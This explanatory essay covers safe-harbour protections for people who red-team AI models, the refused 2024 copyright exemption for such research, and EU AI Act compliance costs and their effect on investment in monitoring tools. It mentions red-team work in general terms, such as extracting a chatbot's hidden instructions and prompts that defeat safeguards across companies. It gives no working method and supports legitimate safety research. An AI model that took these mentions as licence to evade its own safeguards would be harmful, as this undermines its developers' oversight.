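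"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts, Midjourney most often. One of these researchers, the artist Reid Southen, had shown that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted film scenes. Midjourney banned him repeatedly without refunding his subscriptions. Other researchers tested safer subjects than they would have liked, or shared their findings only with friends. Researchers also favoured downloadable models, such as Meta's Llama, because they could test them without an account.

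Longpre and colleagues based much of this on conversations among themselves and their colleagues, and withheld most of the names. They acknowledged that the sample left out anyone the rules had deterred completely. The sample also can't show how common suspensions were. They noted that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

Researchers asked companies to make two promises. One was a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue anyone who tested its model in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. Testers would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period such as 90 days, and leave other people's data alone. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith.

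Under a technical safe harbour, the company would also try not to suspend such researchers' accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake. Without this promise, a researcher protected from a lawsuit could still lose access to the model. Neither promise would protect anyone from prosecution for crimes such as generating child sexual abuse material.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, three of the proposal's authors, then took the idea to policymakers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), they pointed out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research.

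### The copyright exemption refused in 2024

The same researchers also supported Jonathan Weiss's petition to the Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 that would let people study bias in generative models. They wanted the exemption to cover research on other harmful output as well. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

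The opponents included a software industry group and the organisations that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption. They objected that the exemption could cover any device containing AI, including a Blu-ray player. They also argued that the obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office cannot override.

The head of the office, the Register of Copyrights, agreed with that last argument. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she described the research as valuable and probably non-infringing, but recommended refusing the exemption because section 1201 probably didn't apply to it:

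- Most federal trial courts have held that logging in with a valid password is not circumvention, even if the user is breaking the terms of service.
- A limit on how many requests a user can send does not control access to a copyrighted work.
- A model's safeguards don't control access either, because users can still get answers to an almost endless variety of other prompts.

She also found no example of anyone abandoning a study because of section 1201. One team had run only limited tests on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, partly because Baidu restricted the number of requests and suspended accounts after repeated attempts. But the team didn't say that section 1201 or any other legal risk had deterred it. The supporters had also pointed out that OpenAI accused The New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence for a copyright suit. The Register replied that the accusation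 was vague and had no clear link to section 1201.

NTIA, which advises the Copyright Office on these exemptions, supported this one. Companies often give a chatbot hidden instructions and train it not to reveal them. In NTIA's view, unlike the Office's, a researcher who gets the chatbot to disclose those instructions has circumvented a technical measure. NTIA also gave more weight to academics' statements that the law was deterring them. The final rule of October 2024 confirmed the refusal, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

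The researchers were denied an exemption, but the reasoning behind the denial helped them somewhat. If a company sues a tester under section 1201, the tester can now cite the Copyright Office, which doubted that the law covers ordinary prompting. The Register also worried that granting an exemption would wrongly imply that similar research outside it was illegal. But courts don't have to follow her opinion, and a cautious university lawyer may notice that another agency disagreed with part of it.

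The decision also suggests that the main restriction on testing chatbots comes from the companies that make them. This asymmetry differs from the one in the EU's rules on exam monitors because the chatbot's maker sets many of the rules for the people who test it.

### What has changed since

The refusal lasts until at least October 2027, when the next set of exemptions begins. For that round, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for supporters' first comments. The office intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine again, so the exemption for security research should continue. AI researchers can get an exemption in this round only if somebody petitioned for one by the August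 2026 deadline.

Companies have been slow to protect outside researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection. OpenAI invites good-faith hackers to report security flaws. It also chooses its own network of outside testers, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year, as CyberScoop reported in January 2026. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers vulnerability testing of its information systems, and the company asks researchers to coordinate with it before they publish.

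*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by many of the people behind the safe harbour proposal, proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept reports of any kind of flaw and protect the people who send them, and a shared system for passing reports on. Software security already has similar arrangements. AI needs the shared system because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models, so reporting it to only one company leaves the others exposed.

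HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour promise for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, to waive some of its terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. This authorisation matters most under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, where liability depends on authorisation. But adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests a shop's chatbot may need the same promise from the company that made the underlying model.

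Companies make a stronger promise about their most capable models when they sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. They agree to give some independent evaluators free access to these models and not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Each company sets the criteria for choosing its evaluators, so the promise doesn't protect everyone with an ordinary account.

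The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a legal right to data from very large platforms and search engines. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The right applies to a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine. It does not include permission to attack a model's safeguards.

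### Telling testers from attackers

AI companies have a good reason for their restrictions. A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot will write malware sends it the same request as a criminal who wants the malware. The company has to decide within seconds whether to answer, and it can't take an answer back. Answering thousands of test prompts also costs money. The Register of Copyrights cited that cost and the risk of abuse as reasons to hesitate before letting people test models on other people's servers.

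A legal safe harbour can protect researchers without protecting criminals who pose as them, because a court judges what somebody has already done. A criminal is unlikely to report a flaw and wait 90 days before publishing it. Somebody who claims to be a researcher but steals data has broken the safe harbour's conditions, so it doesn't protect them. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, for example, excludes anyone who does research for the purpose of extortion.

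Judging researchers' conduct afterwards works less well for account bans, because companies use bans to stop misuse before it does harm. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that universities and non-profits vet researchers in advance and give them access keys that the company can trace. An institution would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan already does something similar for researchers who study Meta's social media data. If a company didn't want to share the decision about who gets access, it could offer suspended users a transparent appeal.

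Suppose a company's filter flags 20,000 accounts in a month for asking about malware, and 100 of them belong to researchers. Letting users tick a box saying they are researchers would be useless, because criminals would tick it too. If universities had registered 80 of the researchers, the company could leave those accounts open and keep enforcing its rules against everyone else. The other 20 would have to appeal, and could cite the flaws they had already reported.

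Those 20 would mostly be people without an institution behind them, such as Southen. Universities might also refuse to vouch for risky projects, since they would be responsible if something went wrong. An independent researcher is therefore likely to get protection from lawsuits before protection from bans.

A company could reduce the danger of trusting the wrong person by keeping its safeguards on for vetted researchers and promising only that it won't ban them for trying to bypass those safeguards. An impostor could then make more attempts to bypass the safeguards, but wouldn't be given a model without them. The company could also limit testing on the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, to researchers it supervises directly, although it would then be choosing who checks its work on the risks that matter most.

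## What compliance costs and whether it shifts investment

Compliance is one of the costs AI companies weigh when they choose which monitors to build or buy. The most widely quoted EU estimate is that a small company needs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and get one high-risk product through its checks. That figure comes mainly from one expert on medical software, who based it on his experience with a different law.

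### The 2021 study

The European Commission paid for the estimate while it was drafting the AI Act. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, assumed that an average AI product costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks that each planned requirement would create and estimated how long each would take. For one product, they arrived at

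- €10,733 for accuracy and robustness,
- €7,764 for human oversight,
- €4,390 for documents and records,
- €3,627 for information to users, and
- €2,763 for checks on training data.

Compliance costs a total of €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. Companies would do some of this work without a law because they don't want to sell faulty products. The researchers expected this, along with growing experience, to cut the cost by about 36% by 2025.

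A quality management system is a company's set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. Renda and colleagues twice interviewed Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, about these systems. He described a company with 100 employees, no existing system and one medical device to sell.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Setting up the quality system | €80,100–160,100 |
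| Outside audit of the quality system | €32,550–65,100 |
| Information security system and its audit | €62,550 |
| Staff training and documents for the quality system | €4,800 |
| Documents for one product | €10,000–30,000 |
| Outside review of those documents | €3,000–7,500 |
| Total | €193,000–330,050 |

Upkeep adds €71,400 a year, most of it the salary of one full-time employee. A company that already has a quality system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and certify the product.

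At a workshop, six of the 11 respondents considered Cobbaert's figures the most realistic. But most of the experts there thought the study's labour rate of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The estimate also omits the fees of outside lawyers, who charged between €250 and €1,600 an hour, and the sales a company loses while it waits for approval.

An exam monitor, however, doesn't need the outside audits or review, because the vendor assesses its own product. Without those and the separate security system, the total falls to between about €95,000 and €195,000. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the Act still requires the product to be secure.

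Compliance costs more per employee at smaller companies. Renda and colleagues estimate the first-year cost, including upkeep, at €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and €216,000 to €319,000 for one with 50. That is roughly €2,600 to €4,000 per employee at the larger company and €4,300 to €6,400 at the smaller one.

### How 17% became €30 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the study to predict in *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. It also warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product.

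CEPS, the Brussels research institute that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the think tank had apparently applied the 17% to all spending on AI, although the study assumed that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk. The think tank had also ignored the work that companies already do. Both criticisms are right, and they remove most of the €30 billion.

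Their objection to the €400,000 figure is weaker. They suggested that the think tank had simply added a year's upkeep to the highest set-up cost, but the top of the first-year range in their own study is almost the same. The figure is a fair upper estimate, not a typical cost, for a company with 100 employees that starts from nothing.

The Commission's own estimate was lower than 17%. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), it expected the Act to add 6–10% to investment in high-risk systems, including the cost of proving compliance. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, explain that the Commission left out some of the study's cost categories, so the Commission's assessment and the study are separate sources.

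The older numbers are still in use. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats the 17% and €400,000 figures, and the disputed €31bn total appears in the headline of an industry opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

### Newer European estimates

For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model maker Mistral and the defence company Helsing. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, puts the cost of following the standards at about €200,000 a year or more for small and medium-sized companies. That is nearly three times the upkeep Cobbaert expected.

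The opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine attributes a figure of €300,000 a year to the German AI Association. But the document it cites appears to be the study by Kilian and colleagues, so the two figures are not independent. Companies facing new rules also have a reason to expect high costs, and none of them had yet complied with the high-risk duties.

When the Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, it estimated that the changes would save €297 million to €433 million a year. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) shows that at least half of this, about €223 million, would come from dropping a duty on companies to train their staff in AI. That duty applied to AI companies and their customers generally, so removing it does little to narrow the gap between monitors and generators.

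Most of the rest, €68 million to €204 million, would come from delaying the high-risk duties until technical standards were ready. The Commission assumed that complying without standards would cost 34% more, based on a survey of companies that had signed a voluntary pledge on AI. Of the respondents, 60% gave a range for the increase and the others could not. The average is 34% if the missing answers count as zero and about 57% if they are left out. The percentages would fit a survey with only 15 respondents.

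For small monitoring companies, the most important change in the amended Act is that they can use a simpler quality system. The European Commission expected this to help about 7,000 more companies but did not estimate how much each would save. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the savings estimates as too simple and one-sided, and warns that negative effects could outweigh the savings.

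### California's official figures

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) summarises California's published estimates of what draft rules under its consumer privacy act would cost each business. The state's economists expected a privacy risk assessment to take 120 hours in the first year at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. Complying with rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and education would take programmers 240 to 360 hours, or $21,874 to $32,810. The economists expected each later year to cost 15–30% as much as the first.

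California's draft rules were estimated to cost about $3.4 billion statewide in the first year, including $2 billion for cybersecurity audits. The state narrowed the rules before adopting them in September 2025, so the final version should cost less.

Rinehart thinks the official figures are too low, partly because small businesses will have to hire consultants. At $148 an hour, the risk assessment would cost $17,760. He also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 for the first year, while ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. He presents these answers as a rough check. They are weak evidence because a chatbot has no records of what businesses spend.

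The California figures are much lower than the European ones because the duties are lighter. A business has to assess risks, notify people and let them opt out, but it doesn't have to build a quality system. The rules apply to many kinds of software that evaluate people, not only monitors.

### A small detector company and a large generator company

Suppose a company with yearly revenue of €2 million sells an exam monitor, and a company with yearly revenue of €2 billion sells a generative system. If each had to spend €193,000 to €330,000 on a quality system and checks for one product, that would be about 10% to 17% of the first company's yearly revenue and less than 0.02% of the second's.

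The comparison shows the effect of company size rather than a regulatory asymmetry, because a small company selling a chatbot for grading exams would pay the same 10% to 17%. The asymmetry arises because the exam monitor needs the quality system and a general chatbot usually does not. The generator company may also have to pay for duties left out of the example, such as testing its most capable models for systemic risk.

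The example also depends on the small company's circumstances. The table shows how the cost changes under different assumptions, using the 2021 figures.

| Assumption | Cost | Share of €2 million revenue |
|---|---|---|
| New quality system with outside audits | €193,000–330,000 once | 10–17% |
| New quality system without outside checks or a separate security system | €95,000–195,000 once | 5–10% |
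| Upgrade of an existing quality system, with outside audits | €118,000–175,000 once | 6–9% |
| New system with outside audits, spread over five years, plus upkeep | €110,000–137,000 a year | 5.5–7% |

Even these estimates are probably too high for a company with €2 million in revenue, because Cobbaert assumed 100 employees, which such a company could hardly afford. The simpler system for small companies should reduce the costs further.

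The vendor may be able to pass the cost on to its customers. Split among 50 colleges, the yearly cost in the last row is €2,200 to €2,750 per college. Split among 500, it is €220 to €275. The rules therefore favour monitoring companies that already have many customers over new ones, even if no generator company competes with either.

*Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) makes a similar point with a simple model of two companies, each of which pays a fixed amount plus 5% of its revenue to comply. Tripling the fixed amount from 200,000 to 600,000 raises the smaller company's compliance cost by 133% but the larger one's by only 33%. The companies are invented, so the model illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large it is in practice.

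Rules also have effects other than compliance costs. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that most studies leave out effects on consumers' trust. A school might pay more for an exam monitor if the law gave it better reason to believe the monitor's accuracy figures.

### When a burden changes behaviour

A company has a financial reason to run a monitor when

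**avoided losses + required demand > running cost + compliance cost + legal risk of monitoring**

Avoided losses include stolen money and customers who would leave because of abuse. Required demand is what the company gains by meeting a law or contract that requires a monitor, including any penalty it avoids. Legal risk is the risk that monitoring creates minus any risk it removes.

Suppose a small chat service expects a monitor to prevent €60,000 in losses a year and to secure a contract worth another €30,000 that requires one. Running the monitor costs €50,000 and compliance costs €20,000. The service also estimates a 1% chance of a €1 million lawsuit over what the monitor finds, which adds an expected cost of €10,000. The benefits exceed the costs by €10,000, so the service runs the monitor. If a new rule required an audit costing €15,000, the monitor would lose €5,000 a year and the service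 would save money by switching it off. A large platform that gains €4 million a year from its monitor would pay for the same audit and keep the monitor running.

A regulatory burden changes the decision to invest in monitoring only if it is larger than the net benefit of monitoring, so its size alone is a poor guide. Validation could delay US banks' new money-laundering monitors, but it would not end the monitoring, because the law requires it. By contrast, no realistic revenue would make up for the risk that an employee goes to prison for testing an image generator.

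The rule works less well when the legal risk is uncertain. Under the same EU directive, Facebook stopped scanning private messages for abuse images in 2020, but its parent company kept scanning in 2026. A small company may also worry about a lawsuit more than its average cost warrants, because losing one could bankrupt it.

Organizations often have choices besides running a new monitor or having none. A college can hire more invigilators, and a bank can keep an old monitor that its regulator has already accepted. A count of organizations that switch off their monitors would miss those that keep a worse one.

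The rule also leaves out harm to people outside the company. When an exam-monitoring tool wrongly flags a student for cheating, the student is harmed, but the vendor loses no money unless the student sues or the college cancels its contract. Accuracy and oversight duties make the vendor pay to prevent some of that harm. If a tool is profitable only because its vendor doesn't pay for the harm its mistakes cause, losing it may be a good result.

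### Will AI make compliance cheaper?

The 2021 study priced many of these tasks by the hours people would spend on them. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI agents to do much of that work. An agent could follow changes in the law, test other AI systems, write reports, train staff and correspond with regulators. This would help small companies most, since they have fewer customers to spread a fixed cost across.

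O'Keefe and Frazier also propose that some AI rules should take effect only once AI can keep the cost of complying below a set level. Under such a law, a small detector company would not have to hire a compliance team for duties that software could soon handle. But the people the law is meant to protect would have to wait for that protection, and somebody would have to decide when the software was good enough.

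AI could write most of the documents for a quality system, but compliance would probably still cost money. AI can't speed up an outside auditor with a long waiting list. The AI Act also requires a person to oversee a high-risk system, and replacing that person with software would defeat the purpose of the requirement.

Small companies can already use online compliance checkers meant to help them work out what the AI Act requires. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes them as an economical option for companies without legal expertise. But if a checker misses a duty, the company that relied on it would be responsible for the breach, which could be expensive.

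*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* goes further, arguing that manual compliance will become impractical at any price as AI systems grow and change more often. For example, a developer may update a monitor every week to catch new forms of cheating. If each update required new documents, the developer might update the monitor less often, and it would get worse.

### What happened to investment after the GDPR

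The high-risk duties haven't started, so their full effect on investment isn't visible yet. The best available comparison is the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018.

The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the US before and after that date. In a working paper published later in 2018, they found that the number of EU deals fell by 17.6% relative to the US, and the average amount per deal by 39.6%. The comparison removes the effect of anything that changed investment equally in both regions, but not the effect of events in only one. The paper also covered only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

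Another team, led by Rebecca Janssen, studied 4.1 million apps on Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half afterwards. O'Keefe and Frazier, who cite the study, add that the benefit consumers got from apps fell by about a third. That estimate doesn't count any benefit from better privacy, and some of the apps that left may have depended on misusing people's data.

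The closest comparison to monitoring tool providers is the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, the area regulators watched most closely.

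A school that worries about the AI Act might similarly drop a small exam-monitoring company and keep a large one. The recovery in 2018 suggests the effect could be temporary. These studies show that a broad law can reduce investment and favour large companies, at least for a while. But the GDPR applies to anyone who uses personal data, so the studies don't show money moving from monitors to the systems they check.

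### What start-up funding shows so far

Investors expected the AI Act to redirect money. In a 2022 survey of European start-ups and investors, 73% of the venture capital firms expected the Act to make European AI start-ups less competitive, according to the German AI Association. The survey also predicted a shift towards low-risk products, and 16% of the start-ups were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU. The full report, Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), openly argues for more attention to the benefits of AI. Its figures are expectations about a draft law, which some respondents hoped to change.

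In *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe used five language models and human reviewers to classify 628 German AI start-ups. It could classify 559, and judged 25.4% of those to be high-risk. It concludes that the Commission's expected range of 5–15% does not hold for German start-ups.

However, the two figures measure different things. The Commission estimated the share of AI applications that would be high-risk, while the institute counted a start-up as high-risk if any one of its products was. The start-ups had about four products each. If each product had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, about a quarter of the start-ups would have at least one. The German result could therefore be consistent with the Commission's range.

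The high-risk start-ups had raised an average of €7.2 million, compared with €5.7 million for the low-risk ones. The funding data dates from July 2024, just before the Act entered into force, so this difference doesn't show that investors are unconcerned about the high-risk duties. A few well-funded companies also pull up the averages. The median start-up in each class had raised only €1.4 million to €2.4 million, so a first-year compliance cost of €216,000 to €319,000 would take 9% to 22% of all the money it had raised.

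The study doesn't separate monitoring tools from other high-risk products. Many of the high-risk start-ups make medical devices, self-driving technology or recruitment software, so a fall in funding for high-risk start-ups would not necessarily mean less money for monitoring tools.

Regulation can also deter generator companies. According to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. If the rules discourage both kinds of company, the balance between them may not change.

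### The market for oversight tools

Spending on some monitors has grown quickly. The UK government has commissioned regular reports on "safety tech", which includes software that detects abuse, checks users' ages and filters harmful content. In these reports, the British industry's yearly revenue rose from £226 million in the 2020 edition to £314 million in 2021 and £381 million in 2022. This growth came before the Online Safety Act passed in October 2023. Some customers may have been preparing for the law, but others wanted to keep advertisers or protect children regardless.

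Large security companies have also been buying start-ups that test AI models and filter their inputs and outputs. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 bought CalypsoAI for $180 million. These acquisitions reward investors and encourage them to fund similar companies.

Demand for AI security comes largely from businesses that fear hackers and leaks, but the law may also contribute, because the AI Act leaves many cybersecurity tools out of its high-risk class. Investors are putting money into AI security, as they would if they were avoiding heavily regulated monitors such as exam-proctoring tools. They would probably invest in it anyway, because hackers can cost a company far more than a student who cheats in an exam.

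Rules can also create demand for monitors, as California's detection-tool requirement does. *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act Market Analysis*, from the German AI research centre DFKI, lists regulation among the reasons for growing demand for governance tools and finds that European companies specialising in bias detection, transparency and compliance are becoming more visible. The Act may therefore help a company that sells software for testing exam monitors, even though it makes the monitors themselves more expensive to sell.

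Some oversight tools have no obvious buyer. A small forum, for example, may need to detect child abuse images but be unable to pay for a commercial classifier. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit, was founded in February 2025 to provide free, open-source tools for such services. Its backers include Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, and it announced more than $27 million for its first four years. Free software reduces the running cost in the decision rule but not the legal risk. It may not remove the compliance cost either, because the AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems.

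The month after ROOST's launch, OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, more than 1,000 times ROOST's funding. A compliance bill of a few hundred thousand euros can't explain that gap. Investors expect far more people to pay for chatbots than for tools that monitor them.

No study appears to isolate the effect of regulation on investment in monitors. The AI Act may soon make such a study possible. Its high-risk duties will apply to exam monitors from December 2027 but probably not to coursework detectors, although schools worried about cheating buy both. If funding for exam monitors falls after that date and funding for coursework detectors doesn't, the duties would be a likely cause. Researchers would still have to allow for any shift from coursework to supervised exams.
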